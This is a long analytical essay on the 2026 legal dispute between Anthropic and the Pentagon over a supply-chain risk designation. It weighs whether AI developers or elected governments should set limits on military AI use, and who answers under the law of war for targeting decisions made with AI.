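The courts disagreed about the First Amendment, which does not depend on the wording of either statute, partly because they reviewed different acts. The California case included the social media posts and the ban on all business with Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under section 4713. The judges also saw the facts differently. The ultimatum of 24 February supports the D.C. Circuit majority, since Hegseth tied the designation to the contract term two days before Amodei's public refusal. Michael's memorandum supports the California court, since it lists statements to the press among the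 reasons. The government's motives were probably mixed, so the result may depend on whether it must prove that it would have treated a silent company the same way. The government had to prove this in California and failed to do so.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words around it. When a list of specific terms ends with a general one, courts often assume the general term covers only things of the same kind. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" describe hostile acts, so she would limit manipulation to intentionally subversive or deceptive conduct. A company that announces its restrictions is not deceiving anyone. She warned that under the majority's reading the government could designate any contractor that enforces terms officials dislike, even if the terms are lawful and the contractor acts in good faith.

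The text gives each side some support. Congress put "maliciously" before only one verb, which suggests that the others do not all require malice. A supplier might also "extract data" for innocent reasons. But Henderson's reading fits the law's purpose better, because it is odd to call an openly advertised product feature a supply-chain risk.

### Whether the ruling reaches ordinary software

Lawyers for contractors quickly raised a broader objection. The National Law Review summary argues that the ruling could apply to any supplier that can update its software or cut off a customer who does not pay. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) also objects that the ruling creates new uncertainty for contractors.

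Suppose a company rents the Pentagon a program for scheduling aircraft repairs. It runs the program on its own servers, updates it every month, and may suspend the service if a bill goes unpaid for 90 days. A suspension would "deny" the Pentagon use of the program, and an update could "manipulate" how it works. If motive is irrelevant, the company seems to meet the definition even though it has done nothing unusual.

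The objection is largely right about the definition. Katsas could say that Anthropic was already restricting its product, so the case did not require him to decide whether being able to restrict it is enough on its own. But the statute covers a risk that someone "may" act. According to a law firm's analysis, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the opinion also relies partly on updates that Anthropic could in theory push.

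Even when the definition is met, the head of the agency can exclude a supplier only after finding that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. A court can set aside an arbitrary decision. The Pentagon should lose a case against the repair scheduler, because the Pentagon could pay its bills or arrange a backup. But these safeguards look weak after the Anthropic decision. If an agency can reject the alternatives because it wants a clean break, most agencies will be able to give that reason. A more effective restraint may be that the Pentagon cannot function without commercial software and would hurt itself by excluding many suppliers.

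The objection is stronger for AI developers, since they commonly train their models to refuse some requests. The filters that OpenAI plans to run on the Pentagon's classified systems would deliberately limit what the product does, so OpenAI would seem to meet the definition too. The difference is that OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and the Pentagon is content with the arrangement. If officials became unhappy with it, the definition would give OpenAI little protection. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* also concludes that a tool associated with hostile suppliers may now be used against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with operational needs.

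Supporters of the government see this breadth as appropriate. The America First Policy Institute says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that it filed the only outside brief supporting the government, while fifteen supported Anthropic. It argued that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or condition access to critical technology can endanger operations even if the vendor intends no sabotage. This is true, but it is a reason to plan around the risk, and excluding the vendor from all defence work is only one way to do that.

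### Where the case stands

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the dispute raises no legal questions of broad significance for the court to settle (Foretek, 2026). That position is surprising because contractors' lawyers were already treating the ruling as a major expansion of the law, but the government won and has an interest in presenting the ruling as routine.

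Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence, especially if they attracted attention because the court reversed the panels. However, a split panel and a dispute over a statute's meaning do improve Anthropic's chances.

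Meanwhile, the exclusion under section 4713 remains in force. The California judgment removed the other designation and the government-wide ban, but that doesn't help a contractor working for the Pentagon. The government had appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### What the exclusion cost

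The exclusion also affected agencies and companies outside the Pentagon. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. Trade associations told the California court that some of their members' contracts had ended and partnerships had frozen, and that some members would have to re-engineer their products. A standard clause forbids contractors to use excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract". It is still unclear whether that covers an accounting or personnel system that runs on Claude, so some contractors may drop Anthropic completely to be safe.

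Anthropic told the same court that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. But the injunction came within a month, and the reported valuation suggests that Anthropic's wider business did very well. A smaller developer that depended on government work might not have survived long enough to win in court.

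For the Pentagon, the clearest drawback was the time the change took. Its 180 days ran out at the start of September. On 10 September, Michael estimated that about a tenth of the classified work had still not moved, although the work on Maven had moved months earlier. Vincent reported that he expected to finish by the end of the month. Replacing a single supplier took more than six months, even though Hegseth had made it a priority and Anthropic had offered to help.

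It is harder to tell whether users lost anything. Neither Michael's praise for the replacements on Maven nor the anonymous official's preference for Claude at home shows how the models compare on the same classified tasks.

Michael also acknowledged that the Pentagon had made a mistake in being "solely reliant on one model". Even without the quarrel, it would have been in trouble if that model had fallen behind its competitors. The phase-out had already shown how dependent the department was, since Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep supplying its product while calling it a security risk.

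The agreements of May 2026 spread the classified work across several companies. This makes the Pentagon less vulnerable if any one of them has a technical failure or a dispute with it, as long as the models do not all run on the same company's cloud. Switching will still take effort, because integrators have to adapt and retest their software for each model. But a developer that wants to set limits now has less bargaining power than Anthropic had, because the Pentagon can move the work to a competitor that is already on the network and has accepted the Pentagon's terms.

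## Whether the developer or the government should set the limits

Anthropic lost bargaining power when its rivals accepted the Pentagon's terms, but that doesn't mean it was wrong to ask for limits. The court rulings don't settle that question either, since they concern what procurement law and the Constitution allow. The two sides disagree less in principle than their public statements suggest. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the department makes military decisions and may choose its contractors. Emil Michael said the Pentagon wants guardrails if they are "tuned for military applications". The two sides disagree about whether a supplier may insist on limits the law doesn't impose.

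### Who answers to the voters

Michael's main argument against such limits has three premises:

1. People whom voters can remove, and whose acts courts can review, should decide how the state uses force and surveillance.
2. Nobody elects a company's leaders.
3. A company that sets limits stricter than the law takes part of that decision for itself.

The Pentagon's chief technology officer concludes that a company should accept the limits in the law and add none of its own. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* quotes him saying that Congress, the president and the agencies make these policies. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) similarly argues that elected leaders, not contractors, are responsible for the use of force. OpenAI acknowledges in its July 2026 principles that it "is not elected".

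The third premise is the doubtful one. When a company attaches conditions to a product, the government can still reject the offer and buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon did. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit offers a test for when private power becomes a form of rule. He holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if it means well and never does so. A developer with several competitors has little power of this kind over the Pentagon. A sole supplier has more. According to Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026), Anthropic had leverage in February 2026 because Claude was the only AI model on a number of classified systems. Michael's objection was therefore stronger then than it is now.

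It also matters whether the company's limits contradict a decision by Congress. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, points out that Congress has required some reporting but has set no substantive rules on which military uses of AI are acceptable. Much of what Anthropic contested was therefore the department's policy rather than a decision by legislators.

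The department's own safeguards are weaker than Michael's confidence in them suggests. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten is a small sample, and some of the projects were in early stages. But the review's director said the memorandum containing the principles was not a binding instruction.

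### Whether a model is like a fighter jet

Rozenshtein gives the standard comparison, that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then tell it which missions to fly. On this view, AI developers shouldn't choose targets because other military suppliers don't. The Washington Times piece adds that companies had no veto over the use of radar, jet engines and GPS.

The comparison with arms makers is a strong argument against letting a developer approve individual operations, but a weaker one against letting it set general limits. An arms maker can choose what to help with by choosing what to make. A company that objects to cluster bombs can decline to make them and still sell aircraft. A frontier model is one product that can summarise a supply report or profile a city, so its developer can decline a use only by placing a condition on the product. States also fairly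 often place conditions on weapons they supply to other states. Until late 2024, for example, the United States restricted how Ukraine could use American long-range missiles against targets in Russia. But an elected government set those conditions, so they don't show that a company should have the same power.

The Pentagon also argues that suppliers should not impose restrictions on their tools, because forces must know that a tool will work and restrictions make that uncertain. The Republic quoted Michael as saying he needed "a reliable, steady partner" for autonomous weapons. The Internet Governance Project (2026) explains that the military wants no restrictions fixed in advance because future combat is unpredictable.

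Commanders need predictable tools, but tools can be predictable without being allowed for every use. Commanders can plan around a clear exclusion that the department accepted months earlier. Planning is much harder when an exclusion is unclear or when exceptions depend on a phone call, as with those Anthropic reportedly offered in December 2025.

### Refusing a sale and restricting a use

Amodei wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's demand. He assumes that nobody should have to contribute to what they believe is seriously wrong, and that supplying a model for mass surveillance would be such a contribution, so he concludes that the company may withhold the model for that use.

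In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a joint wrong share accountability for it, whatever difference each of them made. He discusses the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War, in which so many airmen took part that hardly any one of them affected the result. His account fits some suppliers better than others. A power company that serves a military base does not normally take part in what the base does, but a developer that adapts its model for intelligence work and sends engineers to help comes considerably closer.

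Rozenshtein, who is otherwise critical of limits set by companies, agrees that a company may decline objectionable work and that the government may then buy from another company. A right to refuse the sale also includes, though less obviously, a right to restrict use afterwards if the buyer accepts the restriction as part of the deal. If developers could not set such restrictions, a developer with one objection would have to supply everything or nothing, and the military might lose the many uses both sides want. Amodei said Anthropic agreed with 98 or 99 percent of the military's uses, according to Fortune (2026).

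A developer's right to set conditions weakens once the deal is made. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that a company can't use its patent to control a product it has sold, though it may still enforce a contract with the buyer. Developers usually license software rather than sell it, so the decision does not apply directly, but it distinguishes between holding a buyer to a promise and keeping control after the sale. A developer has a good claim to enforce conditions the military accepted, but a much weaker claim to add new ones after the military has come to depend on the product. Threatening to add them during an operation would be close to what Pettit means by domination.

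### When a reliability limit ends

Amodei gave different reasons for his two limits. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, an objection that would hold even if the model never made a mistake. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but said today's models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. A limit based on reliability should end when the models improve.

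Developers know things about their models that a customer may not. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI use* quotes Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who defended Anthropic's interest in how the military used Claude because the technology "fails in unpredictable ways". More than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI told the California court that the best available systems could not "safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting", according to Newswav. They worked for Anthropic's competitors, so their support is more persuasive than the company's own assessment. But their brief dates from March 2026, and each new model has to be tested separately.

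Even with good tests, somebody has to decide how many errors are acceptable. Michael's example was a hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond. A system that hits such a missile 80 percent of the time may be worth using if the alternative is to do nothing. The same error rate would be unacceptable in a system that picks out individuals in a crowd. The developer can measure how often the model fails on a given task, but it has no special authority to decide which risks to civilians and soldiers are worth taking.

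The developer alone should not decide when to end a reliability limit, because it has a motive to relax the limit when a large contract depends on doing so, and might equally keep the limit to protect its reputation. The Pentagon has a motive to declare a weapon ready. A better contract would name the task, the test and an evaluator that neither side controls, and would end the limit when the model passed. Amodei said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted. Joint research would have helped, but the two sides would still have needed to agree on a passing score.

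### When the executive decides what is lawful

Amodei also argued that law can lag behind technology, so an act may be legal only because nobody has reconsidered the rule since AI made the act practical. Michael replied that the country has "a robust set of laws about surveillance" and that the department obeys them.

The public cannot always find out how the government interprets those laws, though his reply assumes it can. From 2006 the NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk under secret court orders, after the government persuaded the court that practically all the records were "relevant" to terrorism investigations. Two senators who knew of this interpretation warned the public in 2011 but could not reveal it. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the orders in 2013. Two years later a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorised the collection, and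 Congress ended it. The government had treated the programme as lawful for seven years before the leak, so a promise to use AI only lawfully would not have stopped it.

A company's limit is useful here only if it doesn't depend on the government's view of the law. OpenAI's July principles rule out "unauthorized or unconstrained" domestic collection and analysis, which might still allow a programme with official approval and some internal restrictions. Anthropic's unqualified exclusion of mass surveillance is better in this respect, although it doesn't define "mass".

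Outdated law gives legislators a reason to change it, but doesn't by itself give a company the authority to do so. A company can reasonably claim a right not to take part in a practice while the law on it is unsettled. That claim should not depend on whether one likes the company's politics. Rozenshtein asks readers to imagine an administration in 2029 whose AI supplier refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Anyone who defends Anthropic's right to set conditions has to accept that this supplier may set them too, and that the government may replace it.

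### What one company's refusal achieves

A developer's refusal may seem pointless if a competitor will do the work. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Google and xAI had already accepted "all lawful uses" for GenAI.mil when OpenAI did the same in February 2026. Anthropic's talks later collapsed, and OpenAI's classified agreement followed within hours. Rozenshtein concludes that Anthropic's stance cannot constrain the government.

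Some OpenAI employees therefore wanted their company to supply the military so that xAI's Grok would not gain an advantage, Albergotti reported. Bernard Williams examined this kind of reasoning in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). In his example, George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, learns that a more zealous chemist will take a weapons job if George turns it down. If only consequences count, George should probably accept. Williams thought this left out the important fact that George himself would be doing the work. Kutz would agree that a willing replacement does not excuse the person who takes part. But refusing on these grounds would protect George's conscience without helping the people the weapons might harm.

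Even when rivals accept, a refusal can delay the work and make it more expensive. The Pentagon needed over six months to move its classified work. This delay did not restrain the military much, because in March it was still using Claude to help identify potential targets in the war with Iran, as Fortune (2026) reported. The refusal probably had a greater effect on public knowledge, because it drew attention to contract terms that few outsiders would otherwise have noticed. After a backlash against its own deal, OpenAI added its explicit ban on tracking Americans through purchased data. It also announced that the department would convene a working group with developers and cloud providers on privacy and national security. The backlash would probably have been much weaker without Anthropic's refusal a day earlier.

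A joint refusal by all the leading developers would constrain the government far more than one company's refusal. Google and OpenAI employees called for this in an open letter, asking their leaders to "stand together" against use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. But it would leave the Pentagon with few alternatives, which would make Michael's democratic objection much more serious, and it could raise antitrust questions. Letting one company refuse is justifiable partly because the government can use other suppliers, which is also why a single refusal achieves so little.

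### Employees and opponents of military work

Nearly 900 employees eventually signed that letter, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal. She said surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She objected partly to how the company made the decision, so better contract terms might not have satisfied her.

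In April, about 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to keep the company's AI out of classified work. They wrote that their "proximity to this technology" gave them a responsibility to prevent its worst uses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026). The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reported their argument that "trust us" would be the only safeguard because Google could not monitor a classified network. Google signed a deal allowing classified military use of its AI on the day the letter became public, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

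Employees are unelected, like their chief executives, so they have no better claim to make policy for the armed forces. Their right to withhold their labour is stronger than a company's right to withhold a product, because only people have a conscience. Being able to refuse work also gives them some influence while their skills are scarce. In 2018, employee protests helped persuade Google not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work.

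The 2018 protesters went further than most of those in 2026. Their letter said that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked for a policy against ever building warfare technology. People who hold this view regard Anthropic's two limits as far too narrow, since a model can contribute to a wrongful attack by summarising intelligence or ranking targets for a human to approve. Four organisations made a related point in a court brief that supported neither Anthropic nor the government. They argued that Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons overlooks the danger that semi-autonomous systems pose to civilians (Center for Constitutional Rights, *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court*, 2026).

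The objection correctly identifies a gap in Anthropic's position, but it doesn't show that supplying AI to the military is always wrong. That also depends on whether a country may defend itself and whether AI helps it do so with less harm. Amodei believes democracies need AI for their defence. A pacifist would reject this outright, while someone who accepts defensive war but distrusts the present government might refuse to supply AI only for now.

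### Limits written by a legislature

Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the limits, so that they survive a change of supplier or president. Daniel Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, also called for Congress to step in. OpenAI supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, and named domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons among them. It wrote in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". Even Michael's argument lends some support to legislation, since he objects to limits "above and beyond what Congress has passed", which would not include a statute.

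Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could specify which systems the military may buy, what developers must or must not build into them, and what the department must report. To be effective, the law would have to bind the department whichever model it used, including one it had trained itself, and define its terms precisely. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping had agreed that AI alone must not decide on any major military operation. As Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out, he did not say whether a human would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. A statute that left this open would return the decision to the department's lawyers.

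The phone records programme shows that a statute can also be interpreted in secret. Congress could require the executive to give its legal opinions on AI to the relevant committees and to publish at least a summary. Even so, LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that Congress can regulate government AI in advance only to a limited extent, because developing and deploying these systems involves so many separate choices. A law can forbid profiling a city's residents without a warrant, but it can't sensibly prescribe every test or standing instruction, so legislators would have to delegate those decisions and check the results.

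Such a law needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The annual defence bill is a practical place for it, because Congress passes one every year and presidents are reluctant to veto it. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. But on 20 November President Trump ordered federal contractors to report congressional requests about their work with the executive and to follow White House instructions on withholding privileged communications, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026). To write good limits, legislators would need to know how the military uses developers' models, and the order makes it harder for them to learn this from the developers.

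## Who answers for a military decision made with AI

Even if Congress limited how the military uses AI, officers would still have to decide on individual attacks, and some of their decisions would be wrong. The law of war (international humanitarian law) holds people and states responsible for those decisions, never machines. Responsibility is fairly easy to assign when an officer misuses a tool that works, but much harder when the officer had good reason to trust a tool that was wrong.

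### Recommending a target and attacking one

A decision-support tool gives a person information or a recommendation, and the person decides whether to attack. One such tool produced the summary in the warehouse example. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. The person may not know exactly what it will hit or when, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Such weapons need not use AI. Since around 1980, for example, US warships have carried automatic guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles.

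Armed forces often distinguish between a human "in the loop", who must approve each attack, and a human "on the loop", who can only watch and intervene. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing current practice, so the statement does not contradict the chapter.

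Human approval can also become a formality. If an officer has ten seconds for each recommendation and no other source of information, the software has effectively chosen the target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* therefore argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. This would bring more software under the rules for weapons. But the distinction between decision-support tools and weapon systems still helps in deciding who must answer, because with a decision-support tool at least one person approved the particular attack.

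### From the data to the strike

Suppose the analyst's tool now recommends attacking one of the warehouses, because satellite images show trucks like those of an enemy supply unit. The table shows who has legal duties from the recommendation to the strike.

| Step | Who acts | Main legal duty | Who may have to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering and searching the data | Intelligence staff and the integrator | Staff must take feasible steps to verify the target | Staff, under military discipline; the integrator, mainly under its contract |
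| Producing the recommendation | The model | None | The people and the state that use it |
| Checking the recommendation | The analyst | Take proper care and pass on doubts | The analyst, for neglect of duty |
| Approving the attack | The commander | Distinction, proportionality and precaution | The commander, in a criminal court if the breach is serious and culpable |
| Carrying out the attack | The aircrew | Refuse a clearly unlawful order; stop if the target proves to be civilian | The aircrew |
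| The operation as a whole | The state | Obey the law of war | The state, for breaches by its forces |

Distinction means the commander may attack fighters and military objectives but not civilians or civilian buildings. A warehouse is normally civilian, but it becomes a military objective if its use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires the commander to take feasible steps to verify the target, reduce the harm to civilians and call off the attack if the facts change. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) contains all three duties. The United States never ratified it but accepts the basic duties as binding.

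These duties depend on what the commander knew, or could reasonably have found out, before the attack. If the summary left out the displaced families, and nothing else suggested that they were there, the attack might be lawful even though it killed them. An investigator would then ask whether another check was feasible, such as a second drone flight or a call to an aid agency. Better software can make this standard stricter, because a commander can hardly claim that a check was not feasible if it takes seconds. For example, targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could automatically compare targets with public sites such as Google Maps.

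War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, although some courts have accepted recklessness, so an honest mistake is normally not a crime. Under the principle of command responsibility, commanders can also be guilty if they knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This principle applies poorly to AI, because a model is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. The commander answers instead for the decision to attack and for choosing to rely on the tool. Under the April doctrine, commanders remain responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks, whatever automated tools they use.

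The law often leaves no individual to punish, even when AI is not a factor. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, because the military had mistaken an aid worker for a terrorist. The Air Force's inspector general blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

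The state answers for breaches by its forces even if no court can convict an individual. But if the commander's mistake was reasonable, there may have been no breach, and the families might receive only a voluntary payment. US courts generally do not hear claims over combat operations. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court also shielded contractors from many claims over military equipment built to government-approved specifications. Courts have yet to decide how that protection applies to a general-purpose model, but its developer is probably less likely than the analyst to face consequences.

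### The duty to refuse

Members of the US armed forces must obey lawful orders, and military courts presume that an order is lawful. But service members must refuse an order that a person of ordinary sense would recognise as unlawful, such as an order to shoot prisoners, and if they follow it, they cannot use the order as a defence.

The duty to refuse unlawful orders gives little protection against a bad recommendation. A crew that receives coordinates and a description of an enemy depot has no reason to think the order is unlawful. If the pilot sees children in the yard, she must stop, but at night or from a long distance she may not see them. The analyst has more freedom because a model's recommendation is not an order, so she can reject it without showing that it is unlawful. She may still need a good explanation if her superiors trust the tool and want more targets.

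### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued rules on autonomous weapons in 2012. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the current published version, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing and training. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before forces receive them, with exceptions for some defensive systems. According to the Department of War, people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

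Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for not clarifying the word "appropriate", which was already vague in the 2012 version of the directive. One practical argument for flexibility is that a sailor cannot approve each shot at a missile that will arrive in seconds. The crew exercises its judgement earlier, when it decides that the surrounding area is clear enough to turn the system on. This argument is much weaker for a drone that spends several hours searching a town for people to attack. The word "appropriate" could cover both cases, so an outsider cannot easily tell when an officer has broken the rule. The directive also "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported when the Pentagon issued the 2023 version.

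The directive covers weapon systems and excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons. A tool that only recommends a warehouse as a target therefore normally falls outside it. Critics who want to update the directive for language models are often asking to extend it to a different kind of system.

Its status is uncertain. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum required an update within 90 days, by early September, and annual reviews after that. No update appears to have been published by early December, though the Pentagon may have revised it quietly, as it did the targeting doctrine. The Pentagon also plans to combine the military's scattered drone programmes under an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should be able to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare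 Command*).

Congress could write the central phrase into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee included it in its draft of the 2027 defence bill. The draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This goes further than the directive in one respect, because it would require people to actually exercise the judgement. A weapon can meet the directive's design rule by having a screen and a stop button, even if nobody uses them. The draft does not specify how much judgement is appropriate.

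### The repealed framework of 2024

In October 2024, President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, together with a framework that prohibited some uses of AI by agencies and required extra precautions for others. Under one rule directly relevant to attacks like the one on the warehouse, agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack only with rigorous testing and oversight by trained people responsible for the estimate.

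Trump's June memorandum "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which on a natural reading includes the framework. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the older memorandum outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". EPIC, a privacy organisation, objects that the replacement gives agencies little information on how to protect constitutional rights and civil liberties.

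*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) presents the June memorandum as part of a more cautious turn by the administration. The memorandum partly supports this reading, since it requires AI systems to be tested, reliable and controllable and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for civil liberties. But a general duty is harder to check than a list of prohibited uses. The memorandum also ordered a new governance policy within 90 days and a classified annex, so the public may never see some of the rules that replace the framework.

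### The UN talks

Other countries use different wording for human control, even when they fight alongside the United States. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, Australia's coalition partners use three policy formulations, all based on the same law. Many governments want a treaty with specific prohibitions on autonomous weapons.

On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but it placed no new restriction on any weapon. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, and that the participants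 chose "develop" instead.

About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* points out that the talks work by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere by majority vote, but the states most likely to build these weapons could decline to join.

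### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think no rule can settle who is responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous machine does. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know what it will do and control it. A machine that learns while it operates can change its own rules, so its maker and operator may be unable to predict a particular act. He concluded that it would be unjust to blame either of them if that act causes harm.

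Robert Sparrow applied this reasoning to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly take responsibility for the deaths in it. He argues that nobody can when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. The designers may have warned that it could choose wrongly, and the more autonomous it is, the less its choices can be attributed to them. The commander ordered its use but did not choose the target and could not predict it. The machine cannot be responsible because nobody can meaningfully punish it. He therefore concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

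The argument for a responsibility gap is weakest in the case of the commander. Commanders regularly use weapons without knowing where each shell will land, and they answer for the risk they accept. If tests show that a weapon attacks the wrong target one time in 20, an officer who releases it near a village has knowingly endangered the people there. The gap in responsibility is therefore small for a well-tested weapon that searches for tanks in an empty desert for ten minutes. It is much larger for a weapon that searches a crowded area for days, especially if the tests were poor, because the officer has little basis for estimating the risk.

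Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a decision he made as a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009. He authorised his men to fire after his snipers, machine-gun team and radio intercepts all indicated enemy movement. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He could take responsibility for a result he had not foreseen because he had chosen to fire there. An officer who only activated an autonomous weapon would be answering for a much more general choice.

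Matthias's argument needs some adjustment for the language models on classified networks. Their weights stay the same between updates, so they do not learn on the job as he described, though nobody can predict all their answers. A person also still makes the decisions that the models support. The warehouse case is difficult because the analyst, the commander and the engineers might each have acted reasonably, which would leave nobody to blame. The commander could still be accountable in Bovens's sense if he or she had to explain the decision to a forum that can impose consequences, such as taking the tool out of service.

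### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats often call for "meaningful human control" over weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more precisely by setting two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The commander has a reason to avoid killing families, so a system that does not change its recommendation when families move into the warehouse fails this condition, even if a person approves every strike. Tracing requires at least one person who helps design or use the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for the results. If the analyst does not know that the search excludes the past week's reports,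 and the engineer who does know never thinks about the attacks, neither of them meets this condition.

The account gives a good explanation of why a person who clicks "approve" may have very little control. It also allows for control exercised in advance, as with the automatic guns on a ship. It works best as a standard for designing systems and training their users. It is less useful after a strike because it does not specify how much understanding is enough. It also cannot make up for information that nobody collected. A person who understood the system perfectly could still approve the attack because no source mentioned the families.

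### When the nearest human takes the blame

Holding people responsible for what they cannot control can be unfair. Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly take the blame for its failures, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

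A crash in 2018 fits her account fairly well. An Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a woman crossing the road. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The analyst is in a similar position if her superiors give her hundreds of recommendations a day and her name appears beside each approval. Elish's warning holds best when an organisation sets a pace that makes proper checking impossible. It does not excuse an analyst who ignored a clear photograph of children in the yard. It also does not mean that someone will always take the blame, since armed forces may decide to punish nobody, as happened after the Kabul strike.

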